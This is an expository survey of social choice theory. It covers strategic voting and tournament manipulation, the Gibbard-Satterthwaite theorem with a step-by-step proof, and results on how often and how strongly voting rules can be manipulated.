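# Incentive compatibility and the quality of the winner in voting and tournament rules

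## Voters, contestants and what makes a winner good

Social choice theory studies methods for turning many people's preferences into one decision. The most familiar is an election with a single winner. A sports competition is similar, but uses match results instead of ballots. Both should pick a good winner and give nobody a reason to supply false information, whether by misstating a preference or by losing a match on purpose. These goals often conflict, and since the 1970s economists and computer scientists have worked out how much of one a method must give up to achieve the other.

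### Ballots, matches and rules

Suppose n voters must choose one of m candidates. Each voter ranks all the candidates from best to worst, without ties, and the list of all n rankings is called a profile. A voting rule assigns a winner to every possible profile. If the rule uses chance, it instead assigns a lottery, which gives each candidate a probability of winning. A rule is anonymous if it treats all voters alike and neutral if it treats all candidates alike.

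Three rules recur throughout the subject:

- Plurality elects the candidate with the most first places.
- The Borda rule gives a candidate m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place and so on down to zero, and elects the candidate with the most points.
- The Copeland rule compares the candidates two at a time by majority vote. A candidate's Copeland score is the number of others that he or she beats, with a tie counted as half, and the highest score wins.

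These rules can pick different winners in a real election. *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (McCune and McCune, 2021) discusses the 2009 race for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, which had three serious candidates. Kurt Wright had the most first places, so he would have won under plurality. Andy Montroll had the fewest of the three, but voters preferred him to Bob Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and to Wright by 4,597 to 3,668, so he would have won under both Borda and Copeland. Burlington used instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to their next choice, and Kiss won.

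The Copeland rule uses only the winner of each pairwise comparison and ignores the size of the majority. These pairwise results have the same form as the results of a round-robin competition. A tournament, in the technical sense, is the results of all m(m − 1)/2 pairwise matches among m teams, each match with one winner and one loser. When the number of voters is odd, no pairwise vote can tie, so every profile produces a tournament. Conversely, Altman and Kleinberg (2010) point out in *Nonmanipulable Randomized Tournament Selections* that, by a 1953 theorem of McGarvey, every tournament is the majority outcome of some election. A tournament rule, which maps each tournament to a winner or a lottery over teams, can therefore also serve as a voting rule that uses only pairwise majorities. Plurality and Borda are not such rules, since both depend on candidates' positions on the ballots.

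In an election, the voters have a motive to cheat. They can submit any ranking they like, and they care about every place in it. In a tournament, the motive belongs to the candidates themselves, the teams, who have fewer options. A team can lose a match it would have won, but it cannot declare itself the winner of a match it lost. Its aims are also simpler than a voter's. *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg, 2016) treats a team as indifferent among all outcomes in which another team wins the title. A tournament rule is monotone if no team can raise its own chance of winning the title by losing a match it could have won. Monotonicity does not prevent two teams from fixing the match between them to help one of them win the title, a separate problem that has also caused scandals in sports.

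The corresponding property for voters is strategyproofness, which means that no voter can ever get an outcome they prefer by reporting a false ranking. Lotteries need a more careful definition, because a voter's ranking of the candidates may not determine which of two lotteries they prefer. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give the example of a voter who ranks a over b over c and must compare b for certain with a fair coin toss between a and c. If a, b and c are worth 3, 2 and 0 to this voter, b is better than the coin toss, which is worth 1.5 on average. If b is worth only 1, the coin toss is better. A randomised rule is strategyproof only if no false report raises a voter's expected utility, for any utilities that fit the true ranking.

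### Four yardsticks for the winner

The oldest test of a good winner comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about elections in the 1780s. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in a pairwise majority vote, or a team that wins all its matches. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it selects such a winner with certainty whenever one exists. In sport, Condorcet-consistency is close to a minimum requirement. Schneider and colleagues find it hard to imagine a successful competition in which someone wins every match and receives no prize.

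A Condorcet winner need not exist. Suppose three voters have the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. This is a majority cycle. Whichever candidate wins, two of the three voters prefer the same other candidate. Common rules don't resolve this, since all three candidates tie under plurality, Borda and Copeland.

Such cycles are rare in public elections. Among more than 200 American ranked-choice elections without a runaway favourite, McCune and McCune found only one that lacked a Condorcet winner, the 2021 race for a council seat in Minneapolis. Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 4,324 to 4,098, Gordon beat Robin Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635, and Worlobah beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. Worlobah took the seat under instant runoff and would also have won under plurality, while Arab had the highest Borda score. *Ranked Choice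 Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) documents another American case and concludes that, without a Condorcet winner, it is difficult to say which candidate most deserved to win.

A weaker test still applies when majority preferences form a cycle. A candidate is Pareto-dominated if every voter prefers the same other candidate. Electing a dominated candidate is hard to defend, since every voter would welcome a switch to the other. A rule is ex post efficient if it never gives a dominated candidate a chance of winning. Plurality passes this test because no voter ranks a dominated candidate first. Drawing the winner at random from all the candidates fails it because a dominated candidate could be drawn.

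Both of these tests are all-or-nothing. For a finer measure one can take the score under a familiar rule and ask how close the winner comes to the highest score in the profile. This grades near misses, but the answer depends on the rule that supplies the score. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, uses a stylised American presidential race with four candidates to show how far the measures can part:

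| Candidate | Place for 49% of voters | Place for 48% | Place for 2% | Place for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 1st | 3rd | 2nd | 3rd |
| Bush | 2nd | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Nader | 3rd | 4th | 1st | 4th |
| Buchanan | 4th | 2nd | 4th | 1st |

Gore beats Bush and Buchanan by 51 to 49 and Nader by 98 to 2, so he is the Condorcet winner. But Bush gets 246 Borda points per 100 voters and Gore gets only 200, because almost nobody ranks Bush low. The Borda rule is therefore not Condorcet-consistent, and neither is any other rule that awards fixed points for places on the ballot.

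The last measure is the winner's total cost to the voters, where a cost is a number for how bad a given winner would be for a given voter. Suppose two voters each have a cost of 4 if a wins and 5 if b wins, while a third has a cost of 10 if a wins and 0 if b wins. A majority prefers a, but a's total cost is 18 and b's is only 10. Rankings don't show this difference, because a slight preference and a strong one look the same on the ballot. The majority's choice has 1.8 times the total cost of the best candidate. The distortion of a rule is the worst-case ratio of its winner's total cost to the best candidate's.

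### A false ballot that improves the winner

We can use these measures to assess how a dishonest vote affects the quality of the result. In one example, nine voters choose among three candidates under plurality, with ties broken in favour of a.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b | c |
| 4 | b | a | c |
| 1 | c | b | a |

If everyone votes honestly, a and b get four first places each and a wins on the tie-break, which is the worst possible result for the last voter. If that voter ranks b first instead, b gets a fifth first place and wins. Conitzer and Walsh use a three-voter version of this situation to introduce manipulation.

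But b is also the better winner by most of the tests above. Five of the nine voters prefer b to a and eight prefer b to c, so b is the Condorcet winner and has the highest Copeland score. The Borda scores on the honest ballots are 13 for b, 12 for a and 2 for c. Under plurality, honest voting failed to elect the strongest candidate, and one dishonest vote got b elected.

A false ballot can also make the Condorcet winner lose. With the same nine voters and the same tie-break, the Borda rule elects the Condorcet winner, b, when all ballots are honest. But if one of the four voters who favour a moves b from second place to last, b loses a point, a and b tie on 12, and the tie-break elects a.

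So we can infer little about whether the winner will be worse from the fact that someone could gain by lying. It is easy to make a rule strategyproof if the quality of the winner doesn't matter. A rule that always elects the first voter's favourite is strategyproof, and so is one that ignores the ballots and draws lots. It is harder to get both honesty and a good winner. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that, among rules without chance that allow each of three or more candidates to win, only dictatorships are strategyproof. The important question is therefore how much worse the winner must be if a rule is to be strategyproof.

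### Why honesty is still worth having

If a lie can improve the result, it is unclear why a voting rule should sacrifice anything to encourage honesty. Some theorists argue that democrats should not worry about strategic voting. When supporters of a hopeless third candidate move to one of the two leaders, the outcome may be the same as in a runoff between those two. Conitzer and Walsh reply that this argument assumes voters know who is hopeless. A candidate whom most people like can lose simply because each voter expects the others to vote for someone else. This could happen even if every voter knew the candidate was popular, as long as they did not know that the others knew it too. The count would then appear to confirm that the candidate had no support, and voters would go into the next election with the same mistaken belief.

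Any guarantee about the quality of a winner is a guarantee about the reported rankings, and Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022) observe in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that all the good properties of a rule are in doubt once voters lie. In the nine-voter example, if the last voter reports b, c, a, every ballot ranks b above c, so c looks Pareto-dominated even though it is one voter's true favourite. A Condorcet-consistent rule would elect the Condorcet winner based on the ballots, who may not be the Condorcet winner under the voters' true preferences.

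Voters also differ in how well they vote strategically. Eggers and Vivyan (2019), in *Who votes more strategically?*, used survey data from the British general elections of 2005, 2010 and 2015 to estimate, for each voter, whether switching from their favourite party to another would bring a better expected result. Around half of voters made the correct switch when the incentive was largest. Older voters responded to the incentive more than younger ones, and richer voters more than poorer ones, with little variation by education. These gaps are smaller than the gaps in turnout, but they tend to favour the groups that already vote more. According to the Munk School (2021) at the University of Toronto, a study by Peter Loewen found that richer and better educated voters in Canada tend to be more strategic. The role of education seems to vary between countries, but both findings suggest that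 a rule which rewards strategic voting makes some citizens' votes more effective than others'.

Strategic voting also has drawbacks for voters who are good at it. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Under many rules, the best false ballot is computationally hard to find. The voter must guess who will turn out and how they will vote, and they may be voting strategically too. A wrong guess can leave the voter worse off than an honest ballot would have. For example, someone who abandons c for b will regret it if c falls one vote short. Even if everyone manipulates equally well, most of the effort is wasted, yet no voter gains by being the first to stop.

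A strategyproof rule removes these calculations, because an honest ballot is the best choice whatever the others do. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2016) adds that the result then does not depend on what participants believe about one another, and that the truthful reports are useful to policy makers in their own right.

The revelation principle suggests that a designer might be able to get honest votes without changing the outcome. Suppose voters reach an equilibrium, a pattern of strategic voting in which no one gains by changing only their own vote. The designer could instead ask voters for their true rankings and cast the corresponding strategic votes for them. The outcomes would be the same, and no voter would expect to gain by lying to the designer. But as Conitzer and Walsh explain, this generally guarantees something weaker than strategyproofness. Honesty is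 best on average, given what a voter believes about the others, but it may still be a mistake against the ballots the others actually cast.

Strategyproofness does not guarantee honesty, because people do not always recognise that honesty is safe. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) cites evidence from strategyproof systems for assigning students to degree programmes, where some applicants ranked a programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one, although the scholarship was worth thousands of euros. Strategyproofness is also an extremely strict requirement. Azevedo and Budish stress that a rule fails it if even one participant can gain a tiny amount by misreporting under one combination of preferences.

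## Why every non-dictatorial deterministic rule can be manipulated

Long before there was a proof, people doubted that any reasonable voting rule could be strategyproof. Jean-Charles de Borda is supposed to have told critics that he meant the Borda rule "only for honest men", a reply that Nisarg Shah repeats in lecture slides. In 1961 Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson wrote that a procedure immune to strategic voting seemed unlikely to exist, but they proved this only for a limited class of procedures, as Vlek (2009) notes in *Allan Gibbard*. The philosopher Allan Gibbard published a general proof in 1973. The economist Mark Satterthwaite found the same result independently. According to Eichinger (2009), in *Mark Allen Satterthwaite*, it first appeared in his 1973 doctoral thesis and was published in 1975.

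### The theorem and its conditions

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to a voting rule that meets three conditions:

- Voters may submit any ranking of the candidates.
- The rule returns exactly one winner for every profile, without using chance.
- At least three different candidates can win, each in some profile or other.

Such a rule is strategyproof if and only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one voter, the same in every profile, always gets their favourite among the candidates who can win. A dictatorship is strategyproof because the dictator gets the best available result by voting honestly, and nobody else's ballot affects the result. It is more surprising that no other such rule is strategyproof.

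Each condition is necessary. Suppose only two candidates, a and b, can win, and the majority decides. A voter who prefers a gains nothing by voting for b, because this can only reduce a's support. The same is true of a rule that elects b only with a two-thirds majority, or of any other rule under which extra support never hurts a candidate. This also holds when more than two candidates stand, as long as a and b are fixed in advance as the only possible winners and the rule ignores the rest of each ballot.

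If voters may submit only certain rankings, good strategyproof rules can exist. For example, suppose the candidates lie on a line from left to right, and each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. With an odd number of voters, electing the median voter's favourite is then strategyproof. A rule that uses chance can also be strategyproof. For example, it can draw one ballot at random and elect the candidate at the top. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, so voters have no reason to lie, and no voter is a dictator. Gibbard described all the strategyproof rules that use chance in 1977.

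With a tie-breaking rule, plurality, Borda and Copeland meet all three conditions, and none is a dictatorship. By the theorem, each can therefore be manipulated when there are three or more candidates, except in electorates of one or two voters where the tie-breaking rule might let one voter decide the winner.

Any Condorcet-consistent rule can be manipulated in the earlier majority cycle, where three voters have the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. If the rule elects a, the second voter, who ranks a last, can report c, b, a instead. Two of the three ballots then rank c above both a and b, so c is the Condorcet winner and the rule must elect it. The second voter prefers c to a and so gains from the lie. Because the cycle is symmetric, whichever candidate wins, the voter who ranks that candidate last can gain from the same kind of lie.

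### From honesty to monotonicity

In the general proof, we cannot assume that the rule respects majorities. The version below uses a procedure that Geanakoplos invented to simplify the proof of Arrow's theorem, Benoît adapted to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, and Reny used to prove both results step by step (Eliaz 2004, *Social aggregators*). We assume for now that every candidate can win.

The proof starts from a property that Muller and Satterthwaite studied in 1977. Suppose x wins, and some voters then change their ballots, but every candidate who was below x on a ballot stays below x on it. A rule is monotone in the Muller-Satterthwaite sense if x must still win, however the candidates otherwise move. This property is very demanding, and it differs from the monotonicity of tournament rules. Plurality fails it in the nine-voter example above, where a wins on a tie-break until the last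 voter changes c, b, a to b, c, a. That voter ranks a last on both ballots, so no candidate has overtaken a, but b now wins.

Every strategyproof rule must have this property, as Endriss (2023) shows in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*. It is enough to consider one voter at a time. Suppose x wins, but y wins instead after one voter changes their ballot without moving any candidate from below x to above it.

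- If the old ballot ranks y above x, a voter whose true ranking is the old ballot gains by submitting the new one.
- If the old ballot ranks x above y, the new one does too. A voter whose true ranking is the new ballot then gains by submitting the old one.

Either way, the rule is not strategyproof.

Monotonicity has two useful consequences. The first is unanimity: if every voter ranks x first, x wins. Every candidate can win, so x wins in some profile. If we move x to the top of every ballot in that profile, x still wins because no candidate has overtaken it. Rearranging the candidates below x cannot change the winner.

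The other is ex post efficiency. Suppose every voter prefers a to c, but c wins. If every voter then moves a to the top of their ballot, c should still win, because a was already above c on every ballot and no alternative has overtaken c. But a is now first on every ballot and must win by unanimity, which is a contradiction.

### The pivotal voter becomes a dictator

Now suppose there are three candidates and any number of voters. At first everyone submits a, c, b, so a wins by unanimity. We then raise b one place at a time on the first voter's ballot, from a, c, b to a, b, c and then to b, a, c. We do the same with the second voter's ballot, then the third's, and so on. By the end every voter ranks b first, so b wins. Every ballot ranks a above c throughout, so c never wins. So at some point the winner changes from a to b.

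This can happen only when b overtakes a on some voter's ballot, because until then a has not dropped on that ballot. We call this voter p, for pivotal. The first two rows of the table show the profiles just before and just after the change. In the other rows, we alter the ballots further to find out how much power p has.

| Profile | Each voter before p | Voter p | Each voter after p | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
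| 1 | b, a, c | a, b, c | a, c, b | a |
| 2 | b, a, c | b, a, c | a, c, b | b |
| 3 | b, c, a | b, a, c | c, a, b | b |
| 4 | b, c, a | a, b, c | c, a, b | a |
| 5 | c, b, a | a, c, b | c, a, b | a |
| 6 | c, b, a | a, c, b | c, b, a | a |

The winners in the last four rows follow from monotonicity and efficiency:

- In profile 3, b is still first or last on the same ballots as in profile 2. Nobody has overtaken b, so b still wins.
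- Profile 4 differs from profile 3 only because p has swapped a and b. If c won here, c would also have to win in profile 3, since the swap does not affect c's position. If b won here, b would also have to win in profile 1, where every voter ranks the same candidates below b. Neither is true, so a wins.
- In profile 5, every voter ranks the same candidates below a as in profile 4, so a still wins.
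- In profile 6, the voters after p have moved a below b. Every ballot ranks c above b, so b cannot win. If c won, c would also have to win in profile 5, where the same candidates are below c on every ballot. So a wins again.

In profile 6, a wins although every voter except p ranks a last. In any other profile where p ranks a first, a is at least as well placed on every ballot, so by monotonicity a wins there too. Thus p can always get a elected.

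The choice of a was arbitrary, so for each candidate there is a voter who can always get that candidate elected. These must all be the same voter. If p had this power over a and a different voter q had it over b, p could rank a first while q ranked b first, and both candidates would have to win. So p's first choice wins in every profile, and p is a dictator.

The third candidate is essential in profile 6, where b cannot win because every voter ranks c above b. With only two candidates, nothing rules out a win for b, which is why the theorem does not apply to majority rule. The table also uses all six rankings of three candidates, so the proof can fail if voters are not allowed to submit some of them.

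With more than three candidates, the same table works if all the extra candidates go next to c in a fixed order. If some candidates can never win, we can move them to the bottom of every ballot. This doesn't lower the winner relative to any other candidate, so the result is the same with or without them. The proof then applies to the remaining candidates if there are at least three.

Other proofs add voters one at a time. *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (Demuynck, 2026) follows a 2001 proof by Sen that starts with two voters and extends the result to larger electorates. The key step makes two voters submit the same ballot, which turns a rule for n voters into a rule for n − 1. Satterthwaite's own proof uses the fact that, with three candidates, a new voter can submit six rankings. Each ranking fixes a rule for the existing voters, so he could build every strategyproof rule for the larger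 group from six strategyproof rules for the smaller one.

### Why a different ballot does not help

The proof assumes that ballots are rankings. Gibbard (1973) proved a more general result in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, which shows that having voters grade candidates out of ten, divide points among them, or vote in several rounds does not prevent manipulation. His result applies to what he called game forms. A game form gives each player a set of possible strategies and assigns an outcome to every combination of them, so the result covers any procedure without chance in which people's actions determine the outcome.

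Honesty has no fixed meaning in a game form. For example, if a voter who likes c best, b second and a least must grade each out of ten, there is no obvious honest grade for b. Gibbard therefore asked whether voters have dominant strategies, meaning strategies that bring a result at least as good as any other strategy would, whatever the others do. A game form is straightforward if every player has a dominant strategy for every ranking of the outcomes. Gibbard proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator, a player who can force any of the outcomes by choosing the right strategy.

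When voters grade the candidates, a voter may have no dominant strategy. Suppose the candidate with the highest total grade wins, and a voter who prefers c to b and b to a gives ten points to c and zero to a. The two cases in the table below differ only in the other voters' totals.

| Case | Others' total for a | Others' total for b | Others' total for c | Grade for b that serves the voter best |
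|---|---|---|---|---|
| c has no chance | 50 | 42 | 20 | 9 or 10, so that b beats a |
| c can win | 40 | 46 | 43 | 6 or less, so that c beats b |

No grade for b is best in both cases, so the voter has to guess what the others will do.

To see why every such system has this problem, suppose some grading system gave every voter a dominant ballot. As in the revelation principle, we could then ask voters for rankings and have a computer submit the dominant grades for each ranking. Because those grades are best whatever the others do, nobody could gain by giving the computer a false ranking. The result would be an ordinary voting rule based on rankings that is strategyproof.

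The new rule would also have at least three possible winners if the grading system did. Given any graded ballots that elect x, we can replace them one at a time with dominant ballots for voters who rank x first. Each replacement must give such a voter a winner they like at least as much as x, so x still wins. By the theorem for rankings, the new rule is a dictatorship, and the dictator must have the same power in the grading system.

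### The connection with Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem concerns rules that turn a profile into a single collective ranking. Arrow required the collective ranking to put x above y whenever every voter does, and to order x and y based only on how voters order those two. With at least three candidates, only a dictatorship satisfies both requirements.

Satterthwaite showed that finding a strategyproof voting rule is equivalent to finding a rule that meets Arrow's conditions. Given a strategyproof rule, we can build a collective ranking by comparing two candidates at a time. To compare x and y, we move both to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's order between them, and rank the winner higher. The resulting ranking meets Arrow's conditions, so it has a dictator, and that voter is also the dictator of the original rule. Gibbard's proof uses the same construction.

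Eliaz traces Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to one property. If the collective choice switches from a to b, at least one voter must have switched from preferring a to preferring b. Nipkow (2009), in *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, derived the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's in a form that a computer can check.

### Rules that allow ties

The theorem requires a single winner for every profile, but common voting rules can produce ties. Adding a tie-break, as in the examples above, ensures a single winner, but voters may not know in advance how a tie will be resolved. Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, give the example of the American presidential election of 1824, which went to the House of Representatives, whose decision surprised some voters more than others. A voter who cannot predict the tie-break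 may not know that lying would help.

To extend the theorem to rules that return a set of tied winners, we need to know when a voter prefers one set to another. An optimist compares the best candidates in the two sets, and a pessimist compares the worst. In the version Endriss presents, the Duggan-Schwartz theorem applies when there are at least three candidates and each is the sole winner in some profile. Under these conditions, if neither an optimist nor a pessimist can ever gain by lying, the rule has a weak dictator, a voter whose first choice is always among the winners.

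A weak dictator can be fairly harmless. One example is the rule that returns every candidate with at least one first place. An honest optimist already has their favourite in the set. A pessimist cannot improve the worst candidate in the set by lying, because the other voters' first choices stay in it. Every voter is a weak dictator, so the rule treats voters equally. But in a large election nearly every serious candidate would be among the winners, and some other procedure would have to choose between them.

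Duggan and Schwartz's original version assumes less about who can win outright, but it adds a condition that limits ties. There must be a single winner when every voter submits the same ranking, and also when one voter differs from the others only by swapping the top two candidates. This condition is needed because a rule that always declares a tie among all the candidates would satisfy the other conditions.

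The result depends on what counts as a profitable lie. Take a rule for three voters and three candidates that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise declares a three-way tie. In the majority cycle, the voter with the ranking a, b, c can report b, a, c and make b the sole winner. The lie benefits a pessimist, who expects c to win the tie, but hurts an optimist, who expects a to win it. Duggan and Schwartz count this as manipulation because, whatever each candidate's chances in the tie, some utilities that fit the voter's ranking make a certain win for b better than the tie. But no single set of utilities does this for all possible chances, since the tie-break might favour a almost every time. If a lie counted as manipulation only when one set of utilities made it profitable for all possible chances, this rule would satisfy every condition of their theorem.

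### Rules that return a full ranking

A hiring committee may want a ranking of its applicants rather than just one winner. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) shows that choosing a ranking mostly leaves no more room for a strategyproof rule than choosing a single winner, even though a ranking contains more information.

Voters now have to compare whole rankings. Lederer assumes that they prefer results closer to their own ranking, and measures closeness by the Kemeny distance. This is the number of pairs of candidates that two rankings put in opposite orders. For example, the rankings a, b, c and b, c, a are at distance 2, because they disagree about a and b and about a and c. A ranking rule is strategyproof if no voter can bring the result closer to their true ranking by reporting a false one.

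The Kemeny rule, the best-known rule of this type, chooses the ranking with the smallest total distance to the voters' rankings. It is strategyproof with three candidates and suitable tie-breaking, but not with four candidates. Lederer gives an example with five voters in which the rule returns d, a, b, c. One voter's true ranking is b, c, d, a, which is at distance 4 from this result. If that voter swaps b and c on the ballot, the result becomes c, d, a, b, which is at distance 3 from the voter's true ranking.

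The main theorem shows that other rules cannot avoid the problem. No strategyproof ranking rule is both anonymous and unanimous, where unanimous means that the result puts x above y whenever every voter does. The theorem holds in two cases:

- There are at least five candidates and the number of voters is even.
- There are four candidates and the number of voters is a multiple of four.

Some restriction on the number of voters is necessary, because rules that satisfy all the conditions exist for four candidates and either three or five voters. Lederer proves an impossibility for five or more candidates and any odd number of voters from three up, under the stronger requirement that the result put x above y whenever all voters but one do.

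This theorem also requires the rule to treat all voters alike, whereas the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem requires only that there be no dictator. The stronger condition is needed because some strategyproof and unanimous ranking rules, found by Athanasoglou and colleagues in 2025, are neither anonymous nor dictatorial. How much voters care about the lower places also matters. If they care only about who comes first, the problem reduces to choosing a single winner, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies.

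Lederer proved the theorem with a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. With two voters and five candidates, there are 14,400 profiles, and the rule must choose one of 120 rankings for each. The requirements for a suitable rule become a formula with 227,880 variables and 59,445,060 clauses. The solver showed in less than a minute that no assignment satisfies it, and did the same for four voters and four candidates.

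Two short arguments extend these cases to larger elections. If a rule worked for more candidates, we could build one for fewer candidates by adding dummy candidates at the bottom of every ballot and deleting them from the result. If a rule worked for a multiple of the original number of voters, we could build one for the original number by copying each ballot.

A human-readable version of the two-voter proof is more than 20 pages long and applies strategyproofness over 3,000 times, so checking it by hand would be extremely tedious. Manuel Eberl and Lederer therefore used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify the whole theorem, including the extension to larger elections.

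Lederer also proved by hand that strategyproofness conflicts with majority rule for rankings. When the pairwise majorities form a ranking, it seems natural to require the rule to return that ranking. With at least four candidates and enough voters, no strategyproof rule does this in every such profile.

### How good a strategyproof winner can be

A deterministic rule that picks a single winner is fully strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship or if at most two candidates can ever win. In some profiles, the winner under these rules is very bad.

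Suppose 100 voters choose among five candidates. Under a dictatorship, the winner may be a candidate whom the other 99 voters rank last. This candidate loses every pairwise vote by 99 to 1 and gets 4 Borda points out of a possible 400. If the other 99 voters agree on a favourite, that candidate gets at least 396. A dictatorship is still ex post efficient when every candidate can win, because the dictator's favourite always wins.

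A majority vote between a and b counts every voter's ballot, but only for how it ranks those two. If all 100 voters rank a and b last and second to last among the five candidates, one of them still wins, with at most 100 Borda points. The rule also cannot use the ballots to pick a better pair. A runoff between the two candidates with the most first places can elect any of the five, depending on the ballots, so the theorem applies and the runoff can be manipulated.

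The theorem does not show how good the winners are under non-dictatorial rules. Borda is manipulable, and so is a rule that follows one voter's ballot in every profile but one, yet the two choose very different winners. The theorem also does not show how often a voter could gain by lying, or how much the lie would change the result. Nine voters ranking three candidates can produce 10,077,696 profiles, and a rule counts as manipulable if one voter can gain by lying in just one of them.

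## How much ordinary voting rules can be manipulated, and what that does to the winner

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem would matter little in practice if voters could gain by lying only extremely rarely. Researchers have therefore measured how often voters can succeed by lying, how much they can achieve, and how good the winner is when they act on their incentives.

### How often a lie can succeed

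How often a voting rule can be manipulated depends on how people vote. A common assumption, called impartial culture, is that each voter independently picks a ranking uniformly at random. Every profile is then equally likely, so the chance that someone can gain by lying equals the share of manipulable profiles.

Three teams have proved lower bounds on this share. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) covers three candidates. *The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel) covers neutral rules for four or more, and *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) removes the neutrality condition. Removing it matters because a fixed tie-break usually favours some candidates, which makes the rule non-neutral. If two voters disagree about two candidates,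 an anonymous rule must elect the same candidate whichever voter supports which, so it cannot be neutral.

In the bounds below, C and C′ are positive constants, and ε is roughly the share of profiles in which we would have to change the winner to make the rule non-manipulable. The bounds need a measure like this because a rule that follows one voter's ballot in almost every profile may hardly ever be manipulable.

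| Source | Rules covered | Share of manipulable profiles is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | Three candidates | Cε⁶/n, or C′ε²/n for neutral rules |
| Isaksson and colleagues | Four or more candidates, neutral rules | ε²/(10⁴n³m³⁰) |
| Mossel and Rácz | Three or more candidates | ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷m¹⁶⁶) |

These guarantees are tiny. With 100 voters and four candidates, the share of manipulable profiles guaranteed by the second bound is at most about one in 10²⁸. The third bound guarantees less than a single profile, which adds nothing to the original theorem. Mossel and Rácz did not try to find the best possible numbers. The bounds matter because they shrink slowly, only as fixed powers of n and m. The number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of voters, so if the number of manipulable profiles stayed fixed, their share would shrink exponentially. The bounds rule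 this out for any rule that is far from the non-manipulable ones.

The share can still become small in a large electorate. Under plurality with n voters, it falls at least as fast as 1/√n, because a single vote matters only if the leading candidates are tied or one vote apart, and with random ballots the typical gap is around √n votes. With 100 times as many voters, the chance that any single voter can manipulate is about ten times smaller.

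The proof by Isaksson and colleagues treats each profile as a point, joined to every profile that differs from it in one ballot. The profiles in which a given candidate wins form a region, and a lie can change the winner only at a border between regions. The proof draws many paths from the border between a's and b's regions to the border between c's and d's. Somewhere on each path, at least three candidates can each win within a few ballot changes, so by the original theorem there is a manipulable profile nearby. Only a limited number of paths can lead to the same manipulable profile, so there are many such profiles.

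Friedgut and colleagues point out that no such theorem could hold for every pattern of voting, because voters might produce only profiles in which nobody can gain. In large elections, it is also more useful to ask what groups can do. Xia (2022) derived bounds for coalitions of any size and for a much wider range of voting patterns in *The Impact of a Coalition*.

### Why computational hardness is a weak barrier

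In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed to protect elections by making it too difficult for voters to find a profitable lie, even when one exists. They presented a rule for which finding such a lie is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Bartholdi and Orlin later proved the same for instant runoff.

But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and typical cases may be easy. The hardness also depends on there being many candidates. With four candidates there are only 24 possible ballots, so a voter who knows the other votes can try them all.

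Random search can also work with more candidates. Isaksson and colleagues considered picking a random voter and shuffling four neighbouring candidates on that voter's ballot. For neutral rules and random profiles, this lie succeeds with probability at least ε²/(10⁹n⁴m³⁴), so the expected number of attempts grows at most polynomially in n and m. Hardness may still protect some voters, since only a few might have a lie that succeeds, and real votes are not uniformly random.

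### How many honest votes a lie is worth

Berker and colleagues measure the strength of a lie by comparing it with extra honest votes. The manipulation leverage of a rule is the number of extra copies of a voter's honest ballot that guarantees the voter a result at least as good as their best lie, whatever the other ballots are. A rule with a leverage of zero is strategyproof. The measure requires no assumptions about how people vote or how strongly they prefer one candidate to another.

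The guarantee must also hold for any larger number of copies, because extra honest votes can lead to a worse result for the voter they copy. In one instant-runoff example with 27 voters, adding three copies of a voter's ballot elects that voter's second choice, adding eight elects the last choice, and adding 20 elects the favourite.

Another example, with four candidates, compares instant runoff with Borda. With 101 voters, the profile is:

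| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c | d |
| 1 | d | a | b | c |
| 25 | b | c | d | a |
| 25 | c | d | a | b |
| 49 | d | c | b | a |

Under Borda, d wins with 225 points to 224 for c. Instant runoff eliminates a, then c, and d wins again. The first voter ranks d last and can get c elected under either rule by reporting c, a, b, d. Under Borda, this gives c two more points, enough to beat d. Under instant runoff, it puts c ahead of b once a is eliminated, so b is eliminated next and c beats d by 51 to 50.

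Under Borda, two extra honest copies of the first voter's ballot would also have elected c, by 226 to 225. Under instant runoff, d still wins with up to 23 extra copies, because a is eliminated first and the ballots pass to b. With more copies, b and c can tie for elimination. If c is eliminated, d picks up c's votes and later b's. The voter needs 100 extra copies to be sure of defeating d, at which point the original ballot and its copies form a majority and elect a.

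The leverage of a rule is the worst case over all profiles. The last column gives it for 1,001 voters and five candidates.

| Rule | Manipulation leverage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | m − 2 | 3 |
| Plurality | about n/2 | 500 |
| Maximin | about n(m − 2)/(m − 1) | about 750 |
| Copeland | n − 2 or n − 1 | 999 or 1,000 |
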